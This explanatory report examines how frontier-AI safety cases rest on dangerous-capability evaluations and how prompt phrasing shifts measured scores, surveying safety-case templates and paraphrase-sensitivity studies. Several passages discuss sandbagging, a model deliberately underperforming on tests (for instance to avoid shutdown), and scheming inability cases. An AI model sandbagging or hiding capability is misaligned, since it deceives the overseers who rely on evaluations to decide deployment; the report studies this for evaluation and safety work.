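# Safety cases built on capability evaluations when scores depend on how the question is phrased

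## How a safety case uses tests of dangerous capability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The practice comes from engineering. Britain formally introduced it for the nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and other industries, such as carmaking and healthcare, later adopted it. More recently, AI developers and governments have begun to write safety cases for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) links the safety case to the developer's decision about deployment, which means releasing a system to certain users or using it for certain real tasks. The argument should show that the system is safe enough to deploy in a given way.

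Part of the evidence comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which are sets of tasks that measure how much a model could help someone do things like break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability above which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Most company safety policies work this way, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR.

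Whether a model reaches a capability threshold can determine whether it needs special safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model that reaches none of the company's thresholds as an acceptable risk for further development and release, because it should lack the abilities that severe harm requires. A model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs protective measures, and a safety case then informs the judgement of whether these suffice. Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case" only for models that reach a threshold. The shorter argument for a model below the thresholds is that it needs no special safeguards because it cannot do the harmful thing, whatever anyone asks of it. In a safety case, this claim of incapability is called an inability argument.

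### One question in three phrasings

"Whatever anyone asks" is a large claim to rest on a test, because an evaluator has to ask in some particular words. The text that a model receives is its prompt. It includes the question, the instructions around it, the layout, and any demand about the form of the answer. An item is one question or task in an evaluation, regardless of its wording. A phrasing is one particular wording and layout of an item or its instructions that keeps the meaning and the correct answer. Here is an invented item in three phrasings:

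- "A web page builds its database query by pasting in whatever the visitor types. Name this weakness. Reply with the name only."
- "I look after a small firm's website. Our search box puts the visitor's text into the database query unchanged. What do people call this kind of flaw? Work through it step by step, then give the name."
- "Vulnerability class (visitor input joined to database query string, no checks):"

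The right answer is "SQL injection" each time, and a person who knew it for one version would know it for the others. A language model's reply depends on the exact text it is given, so its results can differ. The version about the small firm encourages the model to work through the problem in its reply, but the version that demands only the name leaves no room for this. A model might treat the bare version as an empty field in a form and add more fields instead of answering. A model with safety training might also decline one version because it sounds like the start of an attack. This item is far too easy to challenge a current model, but the same differences arise with items near the limit of a model's ability.

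Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's measured performance when the phrasing changes but the task does not. It differs from run-to-run noise, which is the variation in results across repeated runs of the same prompt. This noise arises because models usually choose their words partly at random. Between-phrasing variance is the part of the variation in scores that comes from the choice of phrasing.

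Evaluators can address a bad prompt through elicitation, which means bringing out a trained model's abilities with prompts, tools, more computation or further training. If they do too little, they measure less capability than the model would show to a competent user, a problem called underelicitation. If a developer then concludes that the model is safe, based on results that a change of wording would overturn, the conclusion is false reassurance.

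### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Inability is one of several arguments a developer can make. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted these arguments into four categories and illustrated them with reasons to believe that a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who cannot walk yet (inability), may be in jail (control), or may not be someone who steals (trustworthiness). Or a credible head of the security service may say that the diamond is secure (deference). For an AI system, a control argument rests on restrictions such as monitoring, a trustworthiness argument on the system's consistent good behaviour, and a deference argument on the word of AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability first and to move towards deference as models grow more powerful.

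An inability argument is the simplest of the four because it needs no claim about safeguards or motives. But it has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the developer removed every restriction and published the model for anyone to download. In the standard form given by Clymer and colleagues, a red team, whose members play the attacker, works out how users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe. The team then designs "proxy tasks", which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a model unable to do them could not carry out the real plan. The last step is to show that the model fails these tasks even after further training on them.

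Three more claims then need defending. The further training must reliably bring out what the model can do. The model must stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or as people modify it. The red team must be good enough at finding harmful strategies to compete with real users. All three claims concern abilities that the testers did not see but somebody else might. Clymer and colleagues rated the argument as practical and potentially strong, but they doubted that it would last. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

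### From the top claim to the score

Developers relied on inability arguments before anyone had written one out in full. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes inability as the implicit argument behind every use of capability evaluations to show that a system is safe. Researchers at the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, and the Centre for the Governance of AI made the argument explicit in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). The paper focuses on cyberattacks and uses a hypothetical AI system as its example.

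Goemans and colleagues use a notation made up of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, such as "the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk". An argument links a claim to the more specific claims beneath it, either by dividing it into parts or by replacing it with a claim about something similar that people can test. Evidence supports the claims at the bottom. Each argument also depends on a side-claim, for instance that the parts are complete or that the substitute is representative. Goemans and colleagues also record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence.

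The top-level objective is that the system as a whole poses no unacceptable risk. This splits into domains, and the template follows the cyber branch, where it separates novel attacks from conventional ones. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has foreseen, so for novel attacks the developer relies on monitoring after release, with plans for revising the safety case or taking the system offline. Conventional attacks are familiar enough to test. Wording matters even before anyone writes a test prompt, because the top-level objective covers whatever users will type for as long as they have the system. For an open-source model, that period has no end, because people copy and redistribute the model and the developer cannot effectively take it back. A phrasing discovered a year later therefore still counts against the claim that the system poses no unacceptable risk.

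The next step is to turn conventional attacks into risk models, each combining an attacker, a kind of harm and a target. In the worked example, the system helps a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The help is unacceptable if it raises this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. Goemans and colleagues allow the non-expert a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks. In that time, a person can reword a request many times with little effort or expense. The claim is therefore about the best result of many attempts, but an evaluation with one fixed prompt measures only one attempt.

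The template focuses on the easiest risk models and infers that, if the system cannot manage those, harder attacks are unlikely to be a concern. If the system failed the easy attack because of an awkward prompt, anyone using the template would also dismiss the harder attacks without having tested them.

Proxy tasks then take the place of the attack. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters, the flag, hidden in a practice system. A computer can grade them by checking whether the solver has the string. One suite tests discovering weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. The safety case then replaces the claim that the system cannot help the non-expert to the apprentice's level with the claim that the system scores below the threshold on these suites. This substitution is sound only if the tasks predict real ability and the threshold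 score marks the right level. Evaluators can support both points with experiments on people and expert estimates.

A change of wording can undermine either point. The wording of a task is part of its difficulty. The easiest discovery tasks briefly describe a known weakness and ask the model to locate it, so a vaguer description makes the task harder even though the code is the same. The threshold score can be wrong for a similar reason. If it comes from human participants who had clearer instructions than the model, or who could ask what an ambiguous sentence meant, the comparison makes the model look weaker than it is. Goemans and colleagues list as a defeater that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks on which the system does badly. The same pressure could lead them to choose a wording on which it does badly, and a reader who saw only the list of tasks would not notice.

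Evaluators next choose how to run the tasks. In a human uplift study, people attempt them with the model's help through a chat window. In a fully automated evaluation, the model works without a person, often as an agent, with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. A third option, between these two, is to have a person stand by to add prompts or adjust the software. The choice determines how many phrasings the model is tested on. Participants in an uplift study write their own requests, so the study incidentally samples a range of wordings, but only those the participants think of. An automated run may use one set of instructions for everything. A person standing by can correct a model that has misread its instructions, and can vary the help given to find the least the model needs to succeed.

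The bottom level of the safety case is the score, where the claim is narrow enough for anyone to check: the system did not beat the baseline on this suite in this setup. Independent reviewers can look for errors in how evaluators ran or interpreted the test. But if they only repeat the run with the same prompt, they will reproduce any wording problem instead of finding it. Wording can also affect grading when the answers are free text. Evaluators may use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers, and its verdicts can depend on how its own instructions are phrased.

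### Ruling out hidden ability

A low score supports the claims above it only if the model could not have done better. Goemans and colleagues therefore add a claim that the tests did not underelicit the model's capabilities, and they split this claim into two parts.

One part of the argument rules out "prosaic" underelicitation, in which evaluators simply did not try hard enough. They must do at least as much to elicit the capability as the attacker in the risk model could foreseeably do. Limited effort may be enough if that attacker is a novice, but a case about a nation state calls for the best methods known, including careful prompts, tools such as a web browser, scaffolding (software that organises a model's work into steps) and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). Evaluators should revise all of these over several rounds on a development set of tasks, until they see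 no more spurious failures and further effort brings little gain. To avoid overstating how well their prompts work, they can take the final score from a held-out set of items that they did not see while tuning.

The developer can offer a written record of the work as evidence, with transcripts for independent reviewers, and can watch public leaderboards for new techniques. Two defeaters remain. People who discover better techniques may have reasons to keep them secret, and a state may have training data that the evaluators lack. Goemans and colleagues answer both with conservative thresholds, which leave room for some improvement after release.

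Prompt sensitivity belongs mainly in this part of the template, because the definition of a "realistic setting" includes the prompts people may use with the system, along with things such as fine-tuning, computing budget and internet access. A developer who has tried one phrasing has shown little about that setting. Yet the template does not specify how many phrasings to try or how to choose them. Its stopping point is diminishing returns, but if every new prompt is a slight variation on the first, the gains will shrink even though a quite different phrasing would still raise the score.

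The other part of the claim rules out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation, for instance to avoid being shut down. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of that time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Their main safeguard is again fine-tuning, which they argue a model could not resist without a sudden, large jump in ability. Sandbagging and bad prompting can produce the same low score. A clearer prompt helps if the model has misunderstood the task, but it may do nothing if the model has recognised that it is being tested, and wording that sounds like an exam could even trigger sandbagging.

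The last side-claim, that these are the only important sources of underelicitation, is an assumption for which the template gives no evidence. All of this protects against scores that are too low. A prompt can also raise a score by giving away part of the answer, and so cause a false alarm. The template's only protection against this is its general check for errors in the evaluation.

### What capability evaluations assume

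*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) concerns AI systems that covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend, but its account of capability evaluations is general. Evaluators map the capabilities that a harmful outcome would require and how these depend on one another. They define tasks that measure the capabilities, run them, and use each result to estimate the probability that the model can solve the task. Finally, they combine these estimates into a probability that the model has the dangerous capability. In practice, evaluators usually leave some of these steps implicit.

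An inability argument built in this way needs four assumptions:

1. Capability set completeness: the map contains every relevant capability that could let the system cause harm in the given setting.
2. Task suite completeness: the tasks cover every capability on the map, or failure on the existing tasks is a good predictor of failure on the missing ones.
3. Task suite relevance: the tasks are realistic enough for performance on them to predict behaviour in deployment, assuming similar elicitation.
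4. Sufficient elicitation: the evaluators bring out performance close to the ceiling of the model's abilities, or know how to extrapolate from what they observed to that ceiling. This includes the assumption that the model is not sandbagging.

Wording most directly affects relevance and elicitation. Tests are less relevant if their prompts are unlike users' requests, and elicitation is insufficient if a better phrasing would have raised the score. Task suite completeness can suffer too, because a failure caused by a poor prompt doesn't show how the model would do on a similar task that nobody built. Combining the probabilities is also risky if evaluators put the same instructions around every task, because a flaw in those instructions lowers all the estimates together. Twenty failures are then much weaker evidence than twenty independent ones.

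Balesni and colleagues describe three ways a developer can argue that a model is not sandbagging: the model is incapable of it, accurate monitoring would have revealed an intention to do it, or the evaluators took effective steps to prevent it. The main proposal for prevention is to fine-tune the model on examples of the best possible behaviour, using tasks very similar to those in the test. This should also help when a question is poorly worded, since the examples show the model what kind of answer the evaluators want.

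Fine-tuning also has limits. In a task with many steps, the model's earlier outputs can lead it into situations that the training examples did not cover. The examples must also suit the model. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that solves hard physics problems best by writing simulations. If the training examples all use exact mathematics, the model will try simulation less often, and the evaluators will miss its better method.

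### Why one success outweighs many failures

These precautions exist because it is harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability than to show that it has one. As Clymer and colleagues put it, a developer can easily show that a capability is present by demonstrating it on a range of proxy tasks. But a model that fails those tasks might not be revealing what it can do, and careful prompting sometimes raises performance a great deal.

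Let *s(p)* be the model's score on a task under phrasing *p*, ignoring run-to-run noise, and let *T* be the threshold. The model has the capability if *s(p)* reaches *T* for at least one phrasing that a realistic user might try, and lacks it only if the highest score across all such phrasings is below *T*. An evaluator who tests a single phrasing *p₀* learns only *s(p₀)*, which cannot exceed that highest score and may be far below it. A score that reaches *T* therefore shows that the model has the capability, but a lower score shows only that this phrasing did not produce the behaviour, and another phrasing still might.

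A success, too, shows capability only if the model did not guess, recall a published solution or find the answer in the prompt. Even then, solving a proxy task shows ability only at the proxy, which may be easier than the real attack. An evaluator can check most of this by examining the successful run and trying close variants of the task. But to investigate a failure fully, the evaluator would have to search through prompts that nobody has written yet.

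A failure is still evidence that a model lacks a capability, but its strength depends on how often a capable model would fail under the same prompt. Suppose, for illustration, that an incapable model always fails a certain task. If one capable model in ten would also fail it under the tested phrasing, a failure is ten times as likely from an incapable model as from a capable one, which is fairly strong evidence of inability. If half of all capable models would fail under that phrasing, the ratio is only two to one. Running the same prompt a hundred times does not strengthen the evidence if the wording makes the same model fail every time. Trying different phrasings, fine-tuning the model and giving it better tools do strengthen the evidence, because each makes a capable model less likely to fail.

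### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The AI Security Institute, which produced the template, expected the inability argument to weaken as models improved. It wrote that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, and that more capable systems would need arguments about safeguards, which would still contain some claims of inability. Companies have moved toward arguments about safeguards, most visibly for biological weapons. A forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, reports that four companies have said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and that these companies have responded with safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) described a similar procedure for models that reach its critical levels. The company develops a safety case alongside the safeguards, a corporate governance body reviews it, and general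 release follows only if that body approves.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that preset capability levels proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the available science could not establish whether they had passed it. In a running history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) adds that it could rule out one threshold for AI research ability in Claude Opus 4.6 only with assessments more subjective than it would like, so it also published a report on the model's risks.

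The same history includes a real case of underelicitation with an ordinary cause. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in writing before it answers. The small-firm version of the invented question does much the same. The company considered the risk of substantial underelicitation low and began to track such gaps systematically.

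Six outside reviewers have since spent about four person-months examining an inability case for a real model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, because this would require both top human-level stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation, and the model did not have both. The reviewers' report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and others, praises the clarity of the case and the decision to publish it. But the reviewers found moderate support only for the narrow claim that the model does not robustly show such stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind designed, and weak support for the claim that it lacks the ability in deployment. Moving from the first claim to the second means inferring real-world ability from proxy tasks,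 the same inference that a change of wording can break in the cyber template. The reviewers also found that the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested, and that the case contained no proof that the model was not sandbagging.

Feakins and colleagues raise a more basic objection from safety engineering, that safety cases for frontier AI mostly justify a finished system by reporting that tests found nothing wrong with it. They argue that in aerospace, a system is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are one part of the case. They also criticize the cyber template's notation for resting the claim about novel attacks directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Under their approach, the case would depend less on any one test, though the model would be no less sensitive to its prompt.

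Other work focuses on keeping a safety case up to date and making sure people understand it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes reusable templates whose claims draw on continuing evaluation, so that the case changes when new results arrive. It does this because developers discover an AI system's capabilities after training and the system's behaviour varies with prompts. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) asks decision-makers to identify the simplifications in a safety case and judge whether each is true enough for the decision at hand. Using a fixed set of test prompts to represent everything users might type is one such simplification.

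The scope of safety cases is widening too. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" for that documentation. Under such a rule, developers would have to make part of the safety argument before there is a final model to test.

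## How much rephrasing changes a model's score

Small changes to a prompt can change a language model's score. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces and the separators between parts. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by as much as 76 percentage points between formats. In 2024, Moran Mizrahi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the instructions that come with test questions could change which of two models did better.

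The 76-point gap was an extreme case from an old model. A safety case for a current model needs a more typical figure that separates the effect of changing the wording from the effect of changing the layout. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come closer to providing one. Most of them use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items for comparing models.

### Four kinds of change in Brittlebench

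In October 2026, researchers at Meta and two universities published one of the broadest of these studies, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026). They took existing benchmarks and altered the prompts in 15 ways, which fall into four groups:

- Word-level changes: typos, missing function words such as "of" and "to", split words, merged words and extra spaces.
- Padding: five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
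- Added context: a persona for the model, an emotional appeal, or an extra paraphrase that explains the question.
- Paraphrase: the same question with different words, with a different sentence structure, or freely rewritten.

Of these changes, only paraphrasing resembles how evaluators reword a test. The others look more like careless typing or stray formatting, and some are severe. For example, the program that added typos gave each word a 50% chance of an error by default.

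A change counted as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stayed the same and the question kept all the information needed to reach it. A judge model checked 2,400 questions with the riskiest word-level changes and found five failures. In one kind of failure, splitting the phrase "greater than" disrupted the question's logic. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and human annotators rated about 98% of them 4 or 5 out of 5.

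The main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks, which cover general academic knowledge, school science, graduate-level science, mathematics, logic and common misconceptions. Romanou and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and six open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

The table shows how many percentage points the two commercial models lost. Each figure compares the original prompt with the lowest-scoring change in the group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

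| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original accuracy) | 78.6% | 74.0% |
| Word-level changes | −6.5 | −9.3 |
| Padding | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Added context | −1.6 | −4.8 |
| Paraphrase | −0.4 | −5.7 |

Paraphrasing barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's score. Two of the three kinds of paraphrase lowered it by less than half a point, and the third, free rewriting, raised it very slightly. The score fell most when prompts contained random runs of extra spaces, which any careful evaluator would remove.

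GPT-5 lost more, at 5.7 points, but that figure is uncertain. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points, so the result depends heavily on which benchmarks they included. Something other than the new wording may also explain part of the drop, because GPT-5 lost 3.7 points when the only change was extra space around punctuation, and 4.0 points when the prompt gave it a persona. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so they treat its results as a lower bound on how well it can do with altered prompts.

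Adding spaces at both ends of the prompt raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 78.6% to 80.1%, and a paraphrase with a new sentence structure raised the score of the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B from 64.7% to 67.0%. These gains are small, but they matter more to an inability argument than the losses from other changes do.

Romanou and colleagues also ran two open-weight models on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. Word-level changes cut Qwen-32B's score from 37% to 1% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 48% to 2%. The models copied the broken words from the prompt into their code, so the programs would not run. An evaluator who saw only the scores might conclude that these models could not program.

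### Item difficulty and prompt variance

An average drop in score can understate how many answers changed, because a rewording may fix one answer while it spoils another. Romanou and colleagues therefore scored each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, then split the variance of these scores into a part for item difficulty and a part for the prompt.

Let *q* be the share of phrasings under which a model gets a certain item right. Then:

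total variance = variance of *q* across items + average of *q*(1 − *q*)

Here *q* is the share of phrasings under which the model answers an item correctly. The variance of *q* across items reflects item difficulty, and it is high when the model always gets some items right and always gets others wrong. The average of *q*(1 − *q*) reflects the effect of phrasing. For a single item, *q*(1 − *q*) is zero if the model's answer is always right or always wrong, and it peaks at 0.25 if the answer is right under half of the phrasings.

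If a test has three items, and the model always gets one right, always gets another wrong, and gets the last one right under half of the phrasings, then *q*, the share of phrasings under which it gets an item right, is 1, 0 and 0.5. The variance of *q* across items is about 0.17, and the average of *q*(1 − *q*), which is the variance due to the prompt, is about 0.08. The prompt therefore accounts for a third of the total variance of 0.25.

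In Brittlebench, the prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Even when the prompt's share is large, rephrasing can leave a model's total score unchanged, because the model may gain as many right answers as it loses, so the share doesn't measure how much of the score depends on the wording.

Romanou and colleagues point out that the prompt's share is also an upper bound, because they ran each prompt only once. A model that answered every question by tossing a coin would be right under about half of the phrasings of each item, so the formula would assign nearly all the variance to the prompt, even though the wording had no effect. A full version of the formula has another term for run-to-run noise, but estimating it requires several runs of the same prompt. They assumed that this noise was close to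 zero. They set Claude Opus 4.5 to choose its most likely words, which removes most of the randomness, but the output of models that run on a company's servers can still vary a little.

The share also depends on which changes are used. Harsher typos would raise it, and only three of the 15 changes are plain paraphrases. The figures of a half and a quarter are therefore poor guides to what would happen if evaluators carefully reworded a test.

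### Whether written reasoning helps

Written reasoning only slightly reduced the accuracy Claude Opus 4.5 lost to typos, missing function words and extra spaces in a test by Romanou and colleagues. When the model answered without reasoning first, these changes cut its accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%, a loss of 2.8 points. When it reasoned first, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.6%, a loss of 2.4 points. Reasoning gives a model a chance to work out what an awkward question means, but the damaged text may also have harmed the reasoning, which a judge model rated slightly lower when the prompt contained errors.

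This experiment did not include paraphrases. The best evidence on those comes from *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which tested recent models on school mathematics problems. It compared 14 model settings, including reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran every item at least five times, which averages out much of the run-to-run noise. Paraphrasing changed scores by between −2.5 and +1.0 points.

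More reasoning did not reliably help here either. GPT-5 lost 1.2 points with minimal reasoning and 0.1 with medium, but its successor GPT-5.1 lost 2.0 points with minimal reasoning and 2.3 with medium.

GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 5.7 points in one study and 1.2 in the other. These models solve nearly all of the mathematics problems in their original wording, so few are difficult enough for a paraphrase to change the answer. Dangerous-capability tests are often much harder, so a loss of one or two points on easy problems may understate how much rewording affects performance on tasks near the limit of a model's ability.

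Singh and colleagues also report much larger drops, up to 18.5 points, but these come from problems with a different story and different facts, which this report defines as new items rather than new phrasings. Their method also removed some of the variants that other models all handled easily.

### Studies with larger losses

Other researchers have found that rewording lowers scores more. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) studied changes of vocabulary and changes of grammar separately. A language model replaced words with synonyms in one version of each test and rearranged the sentences in another, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones. The researchers then tested 23 models, from very small ones to GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

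On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general academic knowledge, replacing words with synonyms lowered scores by an average of 7.7 points, while changing the grammar lowered them by 1.6. The difference between the two was smaller on SQuAD, where the model has to find an answer in a passage. Synonyms lowered SQuAD scores by 3.4 points and grammar changes by 2.7, on a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers. On AMEGA, a set of open-ended medical questions with a maximum score of 50, synonyms lowered scores by 1.3 points and grammar changes by 0.5.

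Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on particular words than on grammar. But the synonyms sometimes changed more than the style. In one example, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow is "Hierarchy of needs". The reworded version changes this to "Ladder of necessities" and renames the wrong answers as well. Students who had learned the theory under its usual name might hesitate too. The researchers had told the rewriting model to preserve technical terms, but it did not always do so.

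Brittlebench gives a reason to think this matters. Its paraphrases with different words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.1 points. Of the six open-weight models, four dropped by less than a point and two improved. The 1.6-point drop from changing the grammar but keeping the technical terms is probably closer than 7.7 points to the drop a good paraphrase would cause on MMLU.

In a small test, *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) found that two models' accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points when questions were paraphrased. The test used about 300 easy and 300 harder questions from ARC, a benchmark of school science, with one paraphrase of each. The models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, are small by current standards, and each answered questions that the other had paraphrased. Navarro Carranza inspected the paraphrases and found that some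 had added or left out information, so part of the drop reflects changes in the questions' content.

The largest of the paraphrase studies is *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025). It covers 34 models, mostly older ones, and about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each question. Lunardi and colleagues reworded the questions but not the answer options. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did better with the original wording than with a typical mix of wordings, and only one did worse.

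Lunardi and colleagues also found that, on average, 15% to 30% of the questions received at least two different answers across the six wordings. This is far more change than the average scores show. These percentages are also upper limits on the share of questions where rephrasing changed whether the model was correct, because a switch from one wrong answer to another counts too.

Restricting how a model can answer may make it look more sensitive to phrasing than it is. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one polite, random or rude word to each question, which is closer to padding than paraphrasing. They limited seven mostly small models to replies of a single token (a word or part of a word). Adding a random word such as "banana" lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 64.7% to 60.3%. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly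 not statistically significant. Lunardi and colleagues also asked only for the number of the chosen option, so their results may not apply to tests where a model can explain its answer.

In most of these studies, the original wording gave one of the better scores, possibly because models had already seen the public questions during training. Lunardi and colleagues found a hint of this in older benchmarks, where more models did worse on paraphrases, but the trend was not statistically significant. Models would not have seen the questions in a private test of dangerous capabilities, so the first prompt could just as easily be one of the poor ones. The official score would then be too low by about as many points as a model usually loses on a paraphrase.

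### Whether larger models are steadier

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are less sensitive to phrasing. Romanou and colleagues found no sign that size solves the problem. Lunardi and colleagues found that among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones also answered more consistently, with a correlation of 0.79 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more points than smaller ones on MMLU but fewer on SQuAD and AMEGA.

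Much of the disagreement comes from very weak models. A model that is only guessing will score about 25% on MMLU however the questions are worded, since each has four options. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% and lost 0.9 points when Kostić and colleagues swapped in synonyms. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.8% and lost 8.1 points. Qwen3-235B, the largest of the three, scored 85.5% and lost the most in raw points, 9.4.

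The comparison changes when scores are measured from the guessing level, with the larger model being steadier. Llama 3.1 8B was 37.8 points above that level and lost 21% of its lead, while Qwen3-235B was 60.5 points above it and lost 16%.

Weak models also explain an odd result in the study by Lunardi and colleagues. Among smaller models, the less accurate ones were more consistent. The six weakest models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, between 22% and 27%, which is what would happen if each always chose the same option. Such a model would be perfectly consistent because its answer wouldn't depend on the question.

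The measures differ as well. Romanou and colleagues based their conclusion partly on the prompt's share of the variance, which can stay the same while a model improves if both parts of the variance shrink in proportion. Their raw figures do show a slight benefit from size in one family of models, Qwen. The worst paraphrase lowered scores by 1.2 points at 4 billion parameters, 0.6 at 8 billion and 0.5 at 32 billion. The losses from padding did not fall steadily with size and were 7.2, 16.5 and 5.4 points respectively.

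Among models that are clearly better than guessing, larger ones tend to handle paraphrases somewhat better, but the tendency is too weak to rely on for any single model. GPT-5 is one of the strongest models in Brittlebench, yet paraphrasing lowered its score more than any other model's.

### Whether rankings hold

The findings on rankings also seem to conflict. In Brittlebench, a single change to the prompt altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This comparison did not include the commercial models. Lunardi and colleagues report that rankings stayed largely the same on all six of their benchmarks.

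These results conflict less than they seem to because they use different measures. The 63% figure counts any change in the order, even if two neighbours with nearly equal scores trade places. Lunardi and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. All their values were above 0.9.

With six models there are 15 pairs to compare, so swapping two neighboring models lowers tau from 1 to 0.87. With 34 models there are 561 pairs, and tau can stay at 0.9 with about 28 of them in reverse order. A ranking of 34 models can therefore count as stable even if many neighboring models trade places. The wide range of scores among these models, from random guessing to an average accuracy of 87%, also keeps tau high, since a paraphrase is unlikely to lift the worst model above the best.

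The effect of rephrasing also depends on how researchers apply the changes. Lunardi and colleagues picked a wording at random for each question and repeated this 1,000 times. Many of the effects cancelled out, because a paraphrase that hurt a model on one question could help it on another. Romanou and colleagues made the same kind of change to every question, so a model that handled quotation marks badly scored worse throughout the test. Changes to quotation marks and line breaks disturbed the rankings most, and paraphrases much less.

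Kostić and colleagues' results fell in between. Tau was 0.98 or higher on MMLU but only 0.87 to 0.93 on SQuAD and AMEGA. Replacing words with synonyms moved GPT-4.1-Nano down from 8th to 12th place on SQuAD, and changing the grammar moved GPT-OSS-120b up from 14th to 9th.

Replacing words in MMLU questions with synonyms lowered the models' average score by almost eight points but barely changed their ranking. A stable ranking is only limited reassurance for a safety case, because a shift that affects all models equally can still move one of them across a capability threshold.

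### Evidence from tests of dangerous capabilities

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reading, mathematics and programming. An important exception is *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can design harmful changes to proteins. Wang and colleagues gave its 30 scenarios to 15 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They scored each proposal against existing laboratory measurements, so nobody had to make anything dangerous.

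Scores on this test are in standard deviations from the average measured change. Excluding refusals, the models averaged 0.36 when they answered in one go and 0.48 when they could use biological design tools over several rounds. Because the models choose tools and revise their own work, this is also a test of AI agents.

Wang and colleagues used three wordings of every scenario so that the result would not depend on a single phrasing. The wordings differ only in three headings. For example, "GOAL" becomes "PRIMARY OBJECTIVE" in one version and "THE DESIGN OBJECTIVE" in another. The edits total 9 to 51 characters in a prompt of about 5,900, or less than 1%.

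Changing the headings is a much narrower change than any paraphrase in the other studies. Wang and colleagues kept it narrow on purpose, because moving the goal to a more prominent place could change which instruction a model follows. They argue that the spread between the three versions limits how much of the measured risk could be due to wording. However, they give no figure for that spread, and it would cover only the effect of new headings, while users can change the whole request.

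Run-to-run noise would also make the spread hard to interpret. In a separate trial, Wang and colleagues let the models revise their answers without any tools. Changes in individual models' scores ranged from −1.19 to +0.61, which the researchers attributed mainly to randomness. Running three versions of a prompt once each cannot separate this kind of noise from the effect of a heading.

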